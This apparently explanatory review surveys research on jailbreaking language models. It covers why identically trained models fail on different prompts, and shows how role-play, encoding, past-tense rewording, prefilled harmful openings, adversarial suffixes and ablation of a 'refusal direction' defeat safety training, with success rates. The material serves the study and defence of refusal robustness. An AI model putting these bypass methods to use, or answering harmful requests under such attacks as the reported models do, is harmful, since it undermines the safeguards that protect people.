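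The repeats diverged because the hardware does not do the calculation exactly the same way each time. For example, it may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In a separate test of three runs with identical settings, almost all weight tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the network) already differed slightly after one training step. By the end of training, a full repeat's weights were 94% as far from the original run's as the weights of a run with a different seed were.

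The researchers also trained one model with the original's starting weights and another run's data order, and a second with the original's data order and another run's starting weights. The correlation was 0.822 between models that shared only the starting weights, 0.822 between models that shared only the data order, and 0.823 between models that shared neither.

Two models fail on the same prompts because they are built on the same finished base model. Recording the seed used to train the base model would not let a developer recreate a model's weaknesses, but repeating safety training from the same base model with the same seed reproduced the failure profile almost perfectly. The variation between models trained in the same way is an example of underspecification, where the data and training method leave several different solutions open.

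Differences from pretraining can also stay hidden until later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six branches of one pretraining run that differed only in their last 500 million tokens, at most 1% of the number that came before. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the branches were within about one percentage point of each other on refusal and general ability. Identical further training, by DPO or by reinforcement learning, then led to very different results. The branches differed in their training text, which in some cases included safety material, whereas Chang and colleagues' runs of a single recipe differ only by chance. But both experiments suggest that two base models can respond differently to the same safety training.

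### What changes with other safety data

All 150 models learned to refuse from the same safety examples, so the effect of the pretraining run might have been specific to those examples. Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training on the three base models of their main recipe, replacing the 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public datasets. For the same base models and seeds, the gap between models that shared a pretraining run and models that shared only a recipe was 0.178 with the new examples and 0.175 with the original ones.

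The effect of the pretraining run is therefore not limited to one safety dataset. But when Chang and colleagues compared two models built on the same pretraining run, one trained on each set of safety examples, the correlation was only 0.558. They had predicted a figure above 0.811. Changing the safety data affected the failures more than changing the pretraining run did, so they restrict their claim about runs to models with the same post-training.

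Much of the "common" 78% depends on the safety data. Models from different runs of the main recipe correlated at 0.814 when trained on the same safety examples, and at 0.470 otherwise.

The drop came almost entirely from the WildJailbreak prompts. Models with the same pretraining run but different safety data correlated at 0.390 on those prompts, compared with 0.821 on the HarmBench prompts. Only the original safety examples included training prompts from WildJailbreak, so the drop probably occurred because models trained on them had learned to handle that style of jailbreak in particular. On the HarmBench prompts, sharing a pretraining run still mattered slightly more than sharing safety data, since models from different runs with the same safety data correlated at 0.773.

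### How often a model fails

The data recipe has little influence on which inputs a model fails on, but more influence on how often it fails. Chang and colleagues computed each model's average non-refusal rate and adjusted it for the judge's errors. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in this rate across the 150 models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%.

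The 49% is consistent with the 3% in the split of the profiles, because the correlations that the 3% is based on ignore any constant difference in level between models. The averages also differ much less than the profiles do. The standard deviation is only 3.5 points across the averages of the 25 recipes, but about 35 points across prompts for a single model's rates.

The 49% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. When Qwen3Guard was the judging model instead, the recipe's share was 23% and the pretraining run's was 49%. The evidence supports the claim that the data noticeably affects the average, but not that it has the largest effect.

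Even the average is hard to measure with a single model. Among models trained with the same recipe, the average varies by about 2.7 points with the pretraining run and about 2.1 points with the post-training seed. One model's average is therefore typically √(2.7² + 2.1²) ≈ 3.4 points from the true average for its recipe, which is about as much as the recipes differ from each other. When Chang and colleagues compared recipes using one model of each, 23% of the comparisons ranked the two recipes in the opposite order from the averages over all six models.

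Repeating the safety training reduces the error less than repeating the pretraining. Averaging over four separate safety-training runs on one base model reduces it only to √(2.7² + 2.1² ÷ 4) ≈ 2.9 points, while averaging over three base models with one safety-training run each reduces it to 3.4 ÷ √3 ≈ 2.0 points.

### How far to trust the results

The most obvious weakness is the judge, WildGuard, which counts too many responses as non-refusals. When two of the authors labelled 400 responses from the 150 models by hand, they counted about 30% as non-refusals, while WildGuard counted 55%. WildGuard caught nearly all of the non-refusals they found, but they agreed with only 53% of its non-refusal labels. Correcting for this lowers the models' average non-refusal rate from 0.528 to 0.278.

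Repeated judging errors could also inflate the correlations, especially for models with the same pretraining run, which often write nearly identical responses.

To check for this, the same two authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models, without knowing which model wrote each response or how WildGuard had classified it. The models came from two pretraining runs, with two post-training seeds each. The correlation in the human labels was 0.635 between models from the same pretraining run and 0.479 between models from different runs. Both figures are low because they are based on three responses per prompt and are not corrected for noise.

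The difference was 0.156 with the human labels (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294) and 0.203 with WildGuard's labels on the same responses. So WildGuard did not create the gap, although it may have exaggerated it. The human labels are also open to doubt, because the authors disagreed on 332 of the 1,200 responses before discussing them, and the final labels more often followed the author who had registered the study's predictions. Still, the difference was positive with each author's own labels (0.144 and 0.124).

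With Qwen3Guard as the judge, the gap over all 25 recipes was 0.145 instead of 0.173. This is some reassurance, but two judging models can make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) argues that such judges do not measure resistance to attacks reliably and need testing when the attack, the model or the data changes.

A more serious limit is the size of the models. With 1 billion parameters, they are tiny compared with commercial systems, and they are also poorly defended. The first twelve models the researchers examined refused only 70 to 78% of plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the gap would shrink steadily as models grew, but it was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Results from three such small sizes are also weak evidence about models hundreds of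 times larger.

All the base models also come from one collection, and all the safety training follows one procedure, which doesn't use reinforcement learning. The prompts were fixed in advance, so the study doesn't show whether attacks optimised against one run would work on another. They might well transfer less, as the image attacks did.

### Testing a single checkpoint

Safety tests usually examine one checkpoint, a saved version of a model's weights. The next table shows how well findings from one model hold for another. The first row covers prompts that a model answers at least 90% of the time. The second row covers the 10% of prompts that work best on one model, and gives their success rate on the other model divided by their success rate on the first. The third row shows how often two attack templates whose success rates differ by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model rank in the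 opposite order on the other.

| Finding | Same run | Same recipe only | Different recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt works at least nine times in ten on both | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Relative success of the best tenth of prompts | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Order of two templates reverses | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

Strong jailbreaks transfer between identically trained models better than the study's title, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, might suggest. On the prompts that work best against one model, a model from another run of the same training recipe fails only about 7% less often. The 60.9% in the first row is also far above chance, since only about 22% of all prompts work that reliably on a typical model.

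Complete reversals are also rare. Two models that share only a training recipe differ this sharply on an average of about seven of the 3,211 prompts in this comparison, with each of those prompts working at least nine times in ten on one model and at most once in ten on the other. Most of the disagreement between runs is smaller differences in how often a prompt works. These differences add up over many models, and only 0.4% of the prompts worked at least nine times in ten on all 150.

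Rankings of attacks are much less reliable. The best of the 91 templates on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs with different post-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining runs. This measure is harsh, because a tiny change can decide which of several strong templates comes first, and each template's score rests on only 5 to 24 prompts. But even when one template led another by more than 20 points, their order reversed 8.9% of the time on a model from a different pretraining run, compared with 0.05% on a model from the same run. A researcher who tests attacks on one checkpoint may therefore find only the best attack for that checkpoint.

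A model's pattern of failures is distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs as a reference, then matched the other model from each run to the reference with the most similar profile. All 75 matches were correct. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, 98% were correct on average, compared with 1 in 75 expected from guessing. Identifying the data recipe of a run that was not among the references was much harder, with 24 of 50 correct. The method also depends on the safety training. For models trained on the replacement safety data, the researchers needed all the prompts to match all 12 correctly, and with 50 prompts the success rate fell to 14%.

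How much these results matter to a tester depends on the purpose of the test. A company deciding whether a particular checkpoint is safe enough to release can test that checkpoint and ignore other possible runs. If it then repeats the safety training with the examples in a new order, most of its findings should still hold. If it changes the safety data or pretrains a new model, even on the same text, the jailbreaks that worked before are a useful starting point, but it still needs to search again.

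A researcher who wants to show that one pretraining dataset makes models safer than another, or that one attack is generally stronger, needs models from several pretraining runs. Three runs per dataset reduce the error in averages to about two points in these models. Larger models require more computation. Each 1-billion-parameter pretraining run took Chang and colleagues about four days on eight graphics processors, and they cite another team's ten runs at 7 billion parameters, which took about 15,000 processor-hours each. Chang and colleagues also tried to predict a run's particular weaknesses from its base model, which would have required less computation, but the predictions did not reach the accuracy threshold they had set.

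Differences between runs may be useful for defence. Chang and colleagues tested a system that refuses whenever either of two models refuses. Combining models from different pretraining runs of one recipe reduced the share of prompts that worked reliably as attacks 1.28 times as much as combining two models from the same run, and the system refused almost the same number of harmless requests. They had predicted a factor of at least 1.5. The smaller benefit is unsurprising, since the two runs still share most of their weaknesses.

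## How much of the difference comes from safety data and training method?

Chang and colleagues compared 150 models that had all learned to refuse by the same procedure and from the same examples. Commercial models differ in both, because each developer assembles its own safety data and chooses its own mix of supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and usually keeps the details private. These choices could explain many of the cases in which a jailbreak works on one company's model and fails on another's.

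### What the training data leaves open

Safety data can include only some of the endless ways to word a harmful request. The model has to generalise to the rest, and the examples usually allow more than one way of doing so.

Suppose a model detects two cues in requests, an alarming word and a demand for instructions. It adds the weights of the cues it detects and refuses if the total is at least 1. In the safety data, every harmful request contains both cues and every harmless request contains neither, so training requires only that the two weights add up to at least 1. Model A ends up with a weight of 1.2 on the alarming word and 0.3 on the demand, while model B ends up with 0.3 on the alarming word and 1.2 on the demand.

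| Request | Cues present | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, as in training | Both | 1.5, refuses | 1.5, refuses |
| Harmless, as in training | Neither | 0, answers | 0, answers |
| Harmful, with a euphemism | Demand only | 0.3, answers | 1.2, refuses |
| Harmful, framed as a story | Word only | 1.2, refuses | 0.3, answers |
| Harmful, in code | Neither | 0, answers | 0, answers |

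Both models fit the safety data perfectly, but they fail on different disguises. Both also fail on the coded request, which contains no cue that either can detect. Adding refusals of euphemistic requests to the data would require a weight of at least 1 on the demand, which would fix model A's failure on them. It would not constrain the weight on the word, so model B could still answer requests disguised as stories.

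In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the kind they were trained on. These models can still behave very differently on other data. Similarly, a set of equations with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions because there are too few constraints to determine just one.

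They contrast this with structural failures, in which the training data rewards the wrong behaviour. One program for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks did predict cancer in the training pictures, so any program that did well on those pictures would tend to use them, and two identically trained programs should share the defect. Researchers can tell the two apart by repeating the training with different seeds and testing the resulting models on unusual inputs. The models should all get worse in the same way if the failure is structural, but they will differ from one another if the procedure is underspecified.

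McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small output layer. On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

The researchers then tested whether the copies took the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66%. On a similar test with passive sentences, no copy got more than 4% right. The 100 models therefore shared one weakness but differed widely on another. Even on the ordinary test, all 100 got the same 526 sentence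 pairs wrong, roughly a third of a typical copy's errors.

The copies may differ because they learned distinct solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies that handled these sentences relatively well lay in a separate region of the space of possible weights from those that relied on the shortcut. Each region contains weights that fit the training data well.

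McCoy and colleagues guessed that the copies would vary even more if each had its own pretraining run. For refusal, the pretraining run matters a great deal, but the order of the fine-tuning examples hardly affected which jailbreaks worked in Chang and colleagues' models. The BERT results do not fit that pattern. Chang and colleagues cite work on BERT-like models in which changing the fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement than changing the pretraining seed. The BERT copies also started with different output layers, which may partly explain this. Underspecification seems common, but the stage of training that determines the behavior left unspecified by the data can differ from task to task.

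If models diverge because of gaps in the safety data, separately pretrained models should agree most on inputs that resemble that data, and they do. Models that shared a data recipe but not a pretraining run correlated at 0.890 on plain harmful requests and 0.811 on jailbreaks. The safety data also included training prompts from WildJailbreak, and sharing a run raised the correlation less on WildJailbreak prompts (by about 0.14) than on HarmBench prompts (by 0.21). The two sets of prompts differ in other ways too, so this is only modest support.

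### Two accounts of what safety training misses

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can make these aims conflict. For example, it can add an instruction that is harmless in itself but hard to follow while refusing.

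They tested this on 32 harmful requests, taken mostly from the developers' own safety tests. GPT-4 answered 7 of the 32 when told to open its reply agreeably, compared with 2 when told to use a neutral opening. It answered 8 when given rules that excluded the usual language of refusal, and none when those rules were reversed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the conflict between aims matters and that extra text alone does little.

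The second reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests written in forms that its safety training never covered. When Wei and colleagues put the requests into a common computer encoding, GPT-4 answered 34% of them and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. They argue that making models larger won't solve this problem on its own, because a more capable model understands more forms of text that its safety data may not cover.

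Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain jailbreaks by where in the answer safety training has its effect. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and compared the predictions of a safety-trained model and its base model at every token of the answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *p*(*t*) log(*p*(*t*) ÷ *q*(*t*))

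where *p*(*t*) and *q*(*t*) are the probabilities that the safety-trained model and the base model give to token *t*, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when the predictions are identical. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the safety-trained model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.05, the divergence is about 2.65. If the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.50, it is less than 0.001.

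For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Safety training had made the models likely to begin with a refusal, but had much less effect on how they would continue a harmful answer. When Qi and colleagues supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models continued with harmful content more than half the time.

The base models could continue a refusal even before safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only to 2.1% when researchers began its reply with a few words of apology and refusal. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can therefore achieve a low failure rate just by making the first few words of a refusal more likely.

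Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. Supervised fine-tuning rarely includes a refusal partway through an answer, because people who write example refusals don't begin by helping. RLHF scores the model's own replies, so once nearly all its replies to harmful requests open with a refusal, it receives almost no penalty for what would follow a harmful opening. When Qi and colleagues added training examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, the model often became more resistant to several kinds of attack, which supports their explanation.

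Neither account is definitive. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Wei and colleagues' two reasons as a prominent hypothesis and says that researchers still don't understand well why particular jailbreaks work. But both accounts fit a good deal of evidence, including the success of adversarial suffixes, which a search program selects because they make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

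Both also predict that models will share weaknesses. If every developer trains for helpfulness as well as refusal, covers less ground in safety training than in pretraining, and mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, every developer's models should be open to the same broad kinds of attack. This may partly explain why so much of the variation between prompts was common to all of Chang and colleagues' models. Shared weaknesses do not explain why one model answers a particular prompt and another refuses it. Either the models' training must have differed in some relevant way, or it must have left the response to that prompt open and something else determined it.

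### Gaps that one developer closed and another did not

Wei and colleagues' results include clear cases of differences that come from safety training. With one popular role-play template, GPT-4 answered 75% of the harmful requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 97%, but Claude v1.3 answered none. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and Claude even refused a harmless request in the same template. The difference on encoded requests came from ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of them because it usually couldn't decode them.

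Safety training had removed Claude's vulnerability to role-play attacks but left others. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on Claude, and the same was true of the two OpenAI models.

Rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense exposes another such gap. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did such things in the past. They tried up to 20 rephrasings of each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them drew a harmful answer. The success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% with the original requests to 88%. The attack worked less well for harassment and adult content than for hacking or fraud, probably because requests about harassment and adult content contain more words that give them away. Real models may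 thus rely partly on cues like the alarming word in the made-up example.

General robustness can't explain some of the differences between models in this study. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma 2 9B both answered 74% of the requests in the past tense, but in the future tense GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 25% and Gemma answered 59%.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o also differed in which attacks worked on them. According to the same judging model, suffixes found on Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to GPT-4o, while putting requests in the past tense succeeded on 47% and 65%, respectively. Andriushchenko and Flammarion see this as a sign that developers can fix a known attack in newer models and still leave them exposed to new ones.

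R2D2 is a model that was trained to resist adversarial suffixes after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Past-tense requests succeeded against it 98% of the time, the highest rate among the eight models in the main comparison. But R2D2 also answered 23% of the plain requests, so it was less safe to begin with.

These comparisons use finished models, which differ in many ways. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the effect of the data directly by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 refusals of past-tense requests, mixed with different amounts of ordinary conversation. They derived the refusals from 50 of the harmful requests and kept the other 50 for testing.

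| Refusals as a share of the new data | Past-tense requests answered | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to remove the weakness, even for requests that the model had not seen in training. Two models from the same developer could therefore differ completely on this attack because of a very small part of their training data. But the new data also made the model refuse more harmless requests, especially when it contained little ordinary conversation. The experiment doesn't show whether the model also resisted other jailbreaks better.

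It also counts how many requests fail without comparing which ones. Very few experiments change only the safety data and then compare failures prompt by prompt. In the clearest one, Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples and found that sharing a pretraining run mattered about as much as before. They tested only one data recipe and left the DPO data unchanged. Because they replaced all the safety examples at once, the test can't separate the effects of the examples' topics, the style of the jailbreaks and the wording of the refusals.

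### Preference optimisation or imitation

Training method probably also causes some of the differences. Meade and colleagues' suffixes mostly failed on preference-optimised models, but they also tested models trained to refuse by supervised fine-tuning alone. They first sent plain harmful requests from five benchmarks to seven models.

| Model | How it learned to refuse | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
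| Llama 2 7B Chat | Preference optimisation | 0.0% |
| Starling 7B | Preference optimisation | 1.0% |
| DistilLlama2 7B | Imitating Llama 2 Chat | 0.2% |
| Saferpaca 7B | Imitating a few hundred safety examples | 2.1% |
| SelfAlign 7B | Imitating answers generated from written guidelines | 4.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | Imitating a larger chat model | 12.0% |
| Koala 7B | Imitating a larger chat model | 20.4% |

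By these figures, three of the five imitating models were nearly as safe as the preference-optimised ones. The difference appeared when Meade and colleagues searched for suffixes on each model directly. The attack succeeded within the first few steps of the search on DistilLlama2, Saferpaca, SelfAlign and Vicuna, but it worked slowly and only partly on Llama 2 Chat and Starling. Suffixes that worked on the imitating models usually worked on new requests too, including requests about subjects not used in the search.

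DistilLlama2 comes closest to a controlled comparison. Meade and colleagues made it by fine-tuning the Llama 2 7B base model on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had made from the same base model. DistilLlama2 refused plain requests almost as reliably as the chat model but was much easier to jailbreak. Training a model to imitate a robust model's refusals is evidently not enough to make it as robust.

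However, the two models differ in more than training method. DistilLlama2 learned from single exchanges in a collection of chatbot conversations, whereas Meta trained Llama 2 Chat specifically for safety. The other models differ even more. Saferpaca had only a few hundred safety examples, and Starling uses a different tokeniser from Llama 2, so the two can't have the same base model. OpenChat 3.5 had no preference-based safety training, yet it also resisted some of the suffixes that worked on other models. A model's robustness might come from the training method, more safety data, more varied safety data, or the base model.

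The method might matter because supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of the example answers, while DPO compares two answers and so can also teach the model to make a harmful answer less likely. But this depends on which answers the pairs reward. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, DPO on pairs chosen for general helpfulness made models refuse far fewer harmful requests than before. Knowing that a model was trained with preference optimisation is therefore not enough to predict whether it will be safe.

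A model that resists suffixes can also still be vulnerable to other attacks. Llama 2 7B Chat was among the most robust models in Meade and colleagues' tests. It was also one of the two models in which Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changed the first few tokens. It could withstand a long search for a suffix and still continue a harmful answer that someone else had started.

A clean test would start from one base model, use the same harmful prompts for both methods, and compare the failures prompt by prompt. None of these studies did that. They give good reason to think that some safety-trained models are much more robust than their scores on plain requests suggest, and others much less. But we can't tell from them how much of that is due to the method, or whether the method changes which jailbreaks work when two models are equally robust overall.

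### Identical training on slightly different models

The effect of a dataset and training method also depends on the model they are applied to. Lu and colleagues trained six copies of one partly trained model further, varying only the kind of text: general web text, web text filtered another way, mathematics, synthetic educational text, discussion of norms for AI, and safety text that paired harmful scenarios and unsafe drafts with criticism of them. All six copies learned to refuse from the same supervised fine-tuning, and differences between them appeared only with further training.

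DPO for helpfulness lowered the web-text copy's refusal rate on harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points and the safety-text copy's by 24.0. Neither the mathematics nor the filtered web text gave any protection. The text discussing norms contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but had no consistent effect, so the safety-text copy had probably not just memorised refusal phrases.

Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task had a similar effect. Both copies learned to solve about 59% of the problems, but the web-text copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 percentage points and the safety-text copy's by 6.1. Neither kind of further training was meant to change safety behavior, so the loss of refusals was a side effect.

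The timing of the safety text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same filtered web text and safety text, but in opposite orders. On average across three sets of harmful requests, DPO lowered the score by about 21 points for the copy trained on the safety text last and about 36 points for the copy trained on it first.

These results came from unusually early in pretraining, after 49 billion tokens. When Lu and colleagues added the same amount of text after 504 billion tokens, the average protection fell from 9.1 points to 3.0, and after 4 trillion tokens it was about 0.5. The last 500 million tokens probably matter little in a modern model unless developers make that final stage much larger. The safety-text copy had kept a broad tendency to refuse, since it also refused more harmless requests and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two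 copies' outputs were.

Lu and colleagues measured how often the copies refused, so their results do not show whether the copies also failed on different prompts.

Chance during fine-tuning also affects the failure rate. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on general question-and-answer datasets without safety questions. They repeated each setting with five random seeds and measured the share of 440 harmful requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, five versions of Llama trained on the same data for four passes fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests.

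Some of that range comes from random sampling rather than the training seed, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.7. If each request had a 78% chance of success, the standard error from sampling would be √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 440) ≈ 0.02. The success rates of five identical models would then typically span a little under 0.05, about half the observed range. The seed probably mattered too, but this range was the widest among many comparisons, so it overstates how much a new seed usually changes the result.

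The content of the data had a clearer effect. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama again on the same questions but replaced the human-written answers with ones the model had generated itself. Harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers, and it fell after one pass through one of the datasets. Since the questions and the procedure were the same, most of the damage must have come from the human-written answers, which were unfamiliar to the model.

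Fraser and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning, which weakens refusal, rather than the safety training that creates it. Reordering the examples in Chang and colleagues' safety training typically shifted the average non-refusal rate by only about two points and hardly changed which prompts failed.

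## How is refusal represented inside one model?

The evidence so far comes from how models respond to inputs. Anyone with a model's weights can also record the numbers the network computes between the input and the reply, and change them to see how the reply changes. These experiments are relevant to why models fail on different inputs, because two models that refuse the same requests might do so through the same internal step or through quite different ones.

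### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a vector of numbers that encodes what the model has computed about the text up to that token. Each layer adds to the vector and passes it on.

We can think of an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. If activations for French text tend to lie to one side of those for English text, the direction from the average English point to the average French point represents the difference between them. A new activation's projection is how far it lies along that direction, which indicates whether its text is more like the French or the English examples.

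A direction found in this way only shows that the two groups differ. The French examples might also have been longer, or about other topics, and the network might not use the difference. Researchers test whether it does by changing activations along the direction and checking whether the replies change.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and subtracted one average activation from the other:

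*r* = mean of *x*(*t*) over harmful instructions − mean of *x*(*t*) over harmless instructions

Here *x*(*t*) is the activation for instruction *t* at one layer and one token position. The token is one of those the chat format adds after the user's message, so by this point the model has processed the whole request and is about to generate its reply.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Three harmful instructions give (5, 6), (3, 6) and (4, 3), and three harmless ones give (0, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 0). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so *r* is (3, 4), with length 5. Dividing *r* by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), so the projection of an activation is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The projection is 6.4 for the average harmful instruction and 1.4 for the average harmless one. A new request with the activation (4, 2) has a projection of 4.0, about halfway between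 those two values.

Arditi and colleagues calculated this difference at every layer and at each position after the message. They then used separate instructions to choose the version that affected refusal most and other behaviour least. The name "refusal direction" therefore describes the vector's effect when someone changes it. They point out that the vector might represent harm or danger rather than refusal.

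### Does the direction cause refusal?

The 13 open chat models tested came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning alone and others through preference optimisation.

Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, the altered Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga can be dangerous. In the two-number example, adding (3, 4) to the average harmless activation turns it into the average harmful one.

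The opposite test is ablation, which removes only the part of each activation that lies along the direction. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and ablation prevented most of these refusals. The effect was fairly specific, since scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed for most models, although scores on a test about common misconceptions consistently fell.

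Together, the two tests are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusal, but they don't show that refusal depends on it alone. Llama 2 7B's default system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, includes safety rules. With the direction ablated, the model gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with this prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, whose default prompt is minimal, the figures were 79.2% and 74.8%. Llama 2 could evidently still refuse without the direction. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the wording of the prompt is only part of the reason.

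Arditi and colleagues tested whether a jailbreak, which changes only the input, affects the same direction, using one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They gave the model 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction with no suffix and with the random one. With the adversarial suffix, they pointed along it about as little as they did for harmless instructions.

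Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the instruction. When the adversarial suffix was present, they drew more on the suffix.

The random suffixes show that adding text is not enough by itself to weaken the signal. But this was one suffix on one small model, and personas or translations may work differently.

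### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) asked whether other directions have the same effects. They searched with a program instead of subtracting averages, looking for directions that cause refusal when added and prevent it when ablated, with little effect on answers to harmless requests.

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for cones of such directions. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basis directions in which no weight is negative. In two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0, 1) define a cone that contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Some directions in the larger cones had little effect, and in the smaller Qwen models this began at lower cone dimensions. A possible reason is that small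 models have less room for these directions, since an activation has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter one.

The directions in a cone could still all belong to one mechanism. Removing one direction from an activation doesn't change the projection onto an orthogonal direction, but later layers can mix the two. Wollschläger and colleagues found a direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

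They therefore set a stricter test, in which ablating one direction must leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed and still affected refusal, although those found later in the search had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of them together had a larger effect than ablating one. Combining differences between averages from several layers did not increase the effect in this way. The researchers also showed that an adversarial suffix could suppress one of the new directions, so at least that one responds to input.

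These results are strong evidence for several mechanisms within one model. However, Wollschläger and colleagues used the same target answers in every search, and they had generated those answers with the help of the original refusal direction. They acknowledge that the shared targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

Refusal may also be spread over more directions in some models than in others. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that in a small Qwen model, the difference between averages predicted refusal poorly. It ranked a refused request above an answered one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal was spread over many directions in that model, but lay essentially along one in SmolLM2-1.7B, which is also small.

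### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later.

The informative cases were the harmful requests that the model answered and the harmless ones that it refused. Activations for answered harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, and those for other answered requests at the end of the prompt. Activations for refused harmless requests resembled those for other harmless requests at the earlier position, and those for other refused requests at the later one. Zhao and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier position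 and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama 2, these directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

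A reader of the online post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that "No" is not a refusal to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction seems to work at a shallow level, by making refusal words more likely. Another of their examples supports this. Adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer about a bomb-making request from "Certainly", which correctly marked the request as harmful, to "No". If the direction had made the model rate the request as more harmful, the answer should have stayed "Certainly".

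Because the harmfulness and refusal signals are separate, a jailbreak can work by disguising the harm so that the model doesn't detect it, or the model can detect the harm and still not refuse. Two models could therefore answer the same jailbreak for different reasons. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. A detector based on Qwen2's own harmfulness signal caught 75% of harmful prompts that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text.

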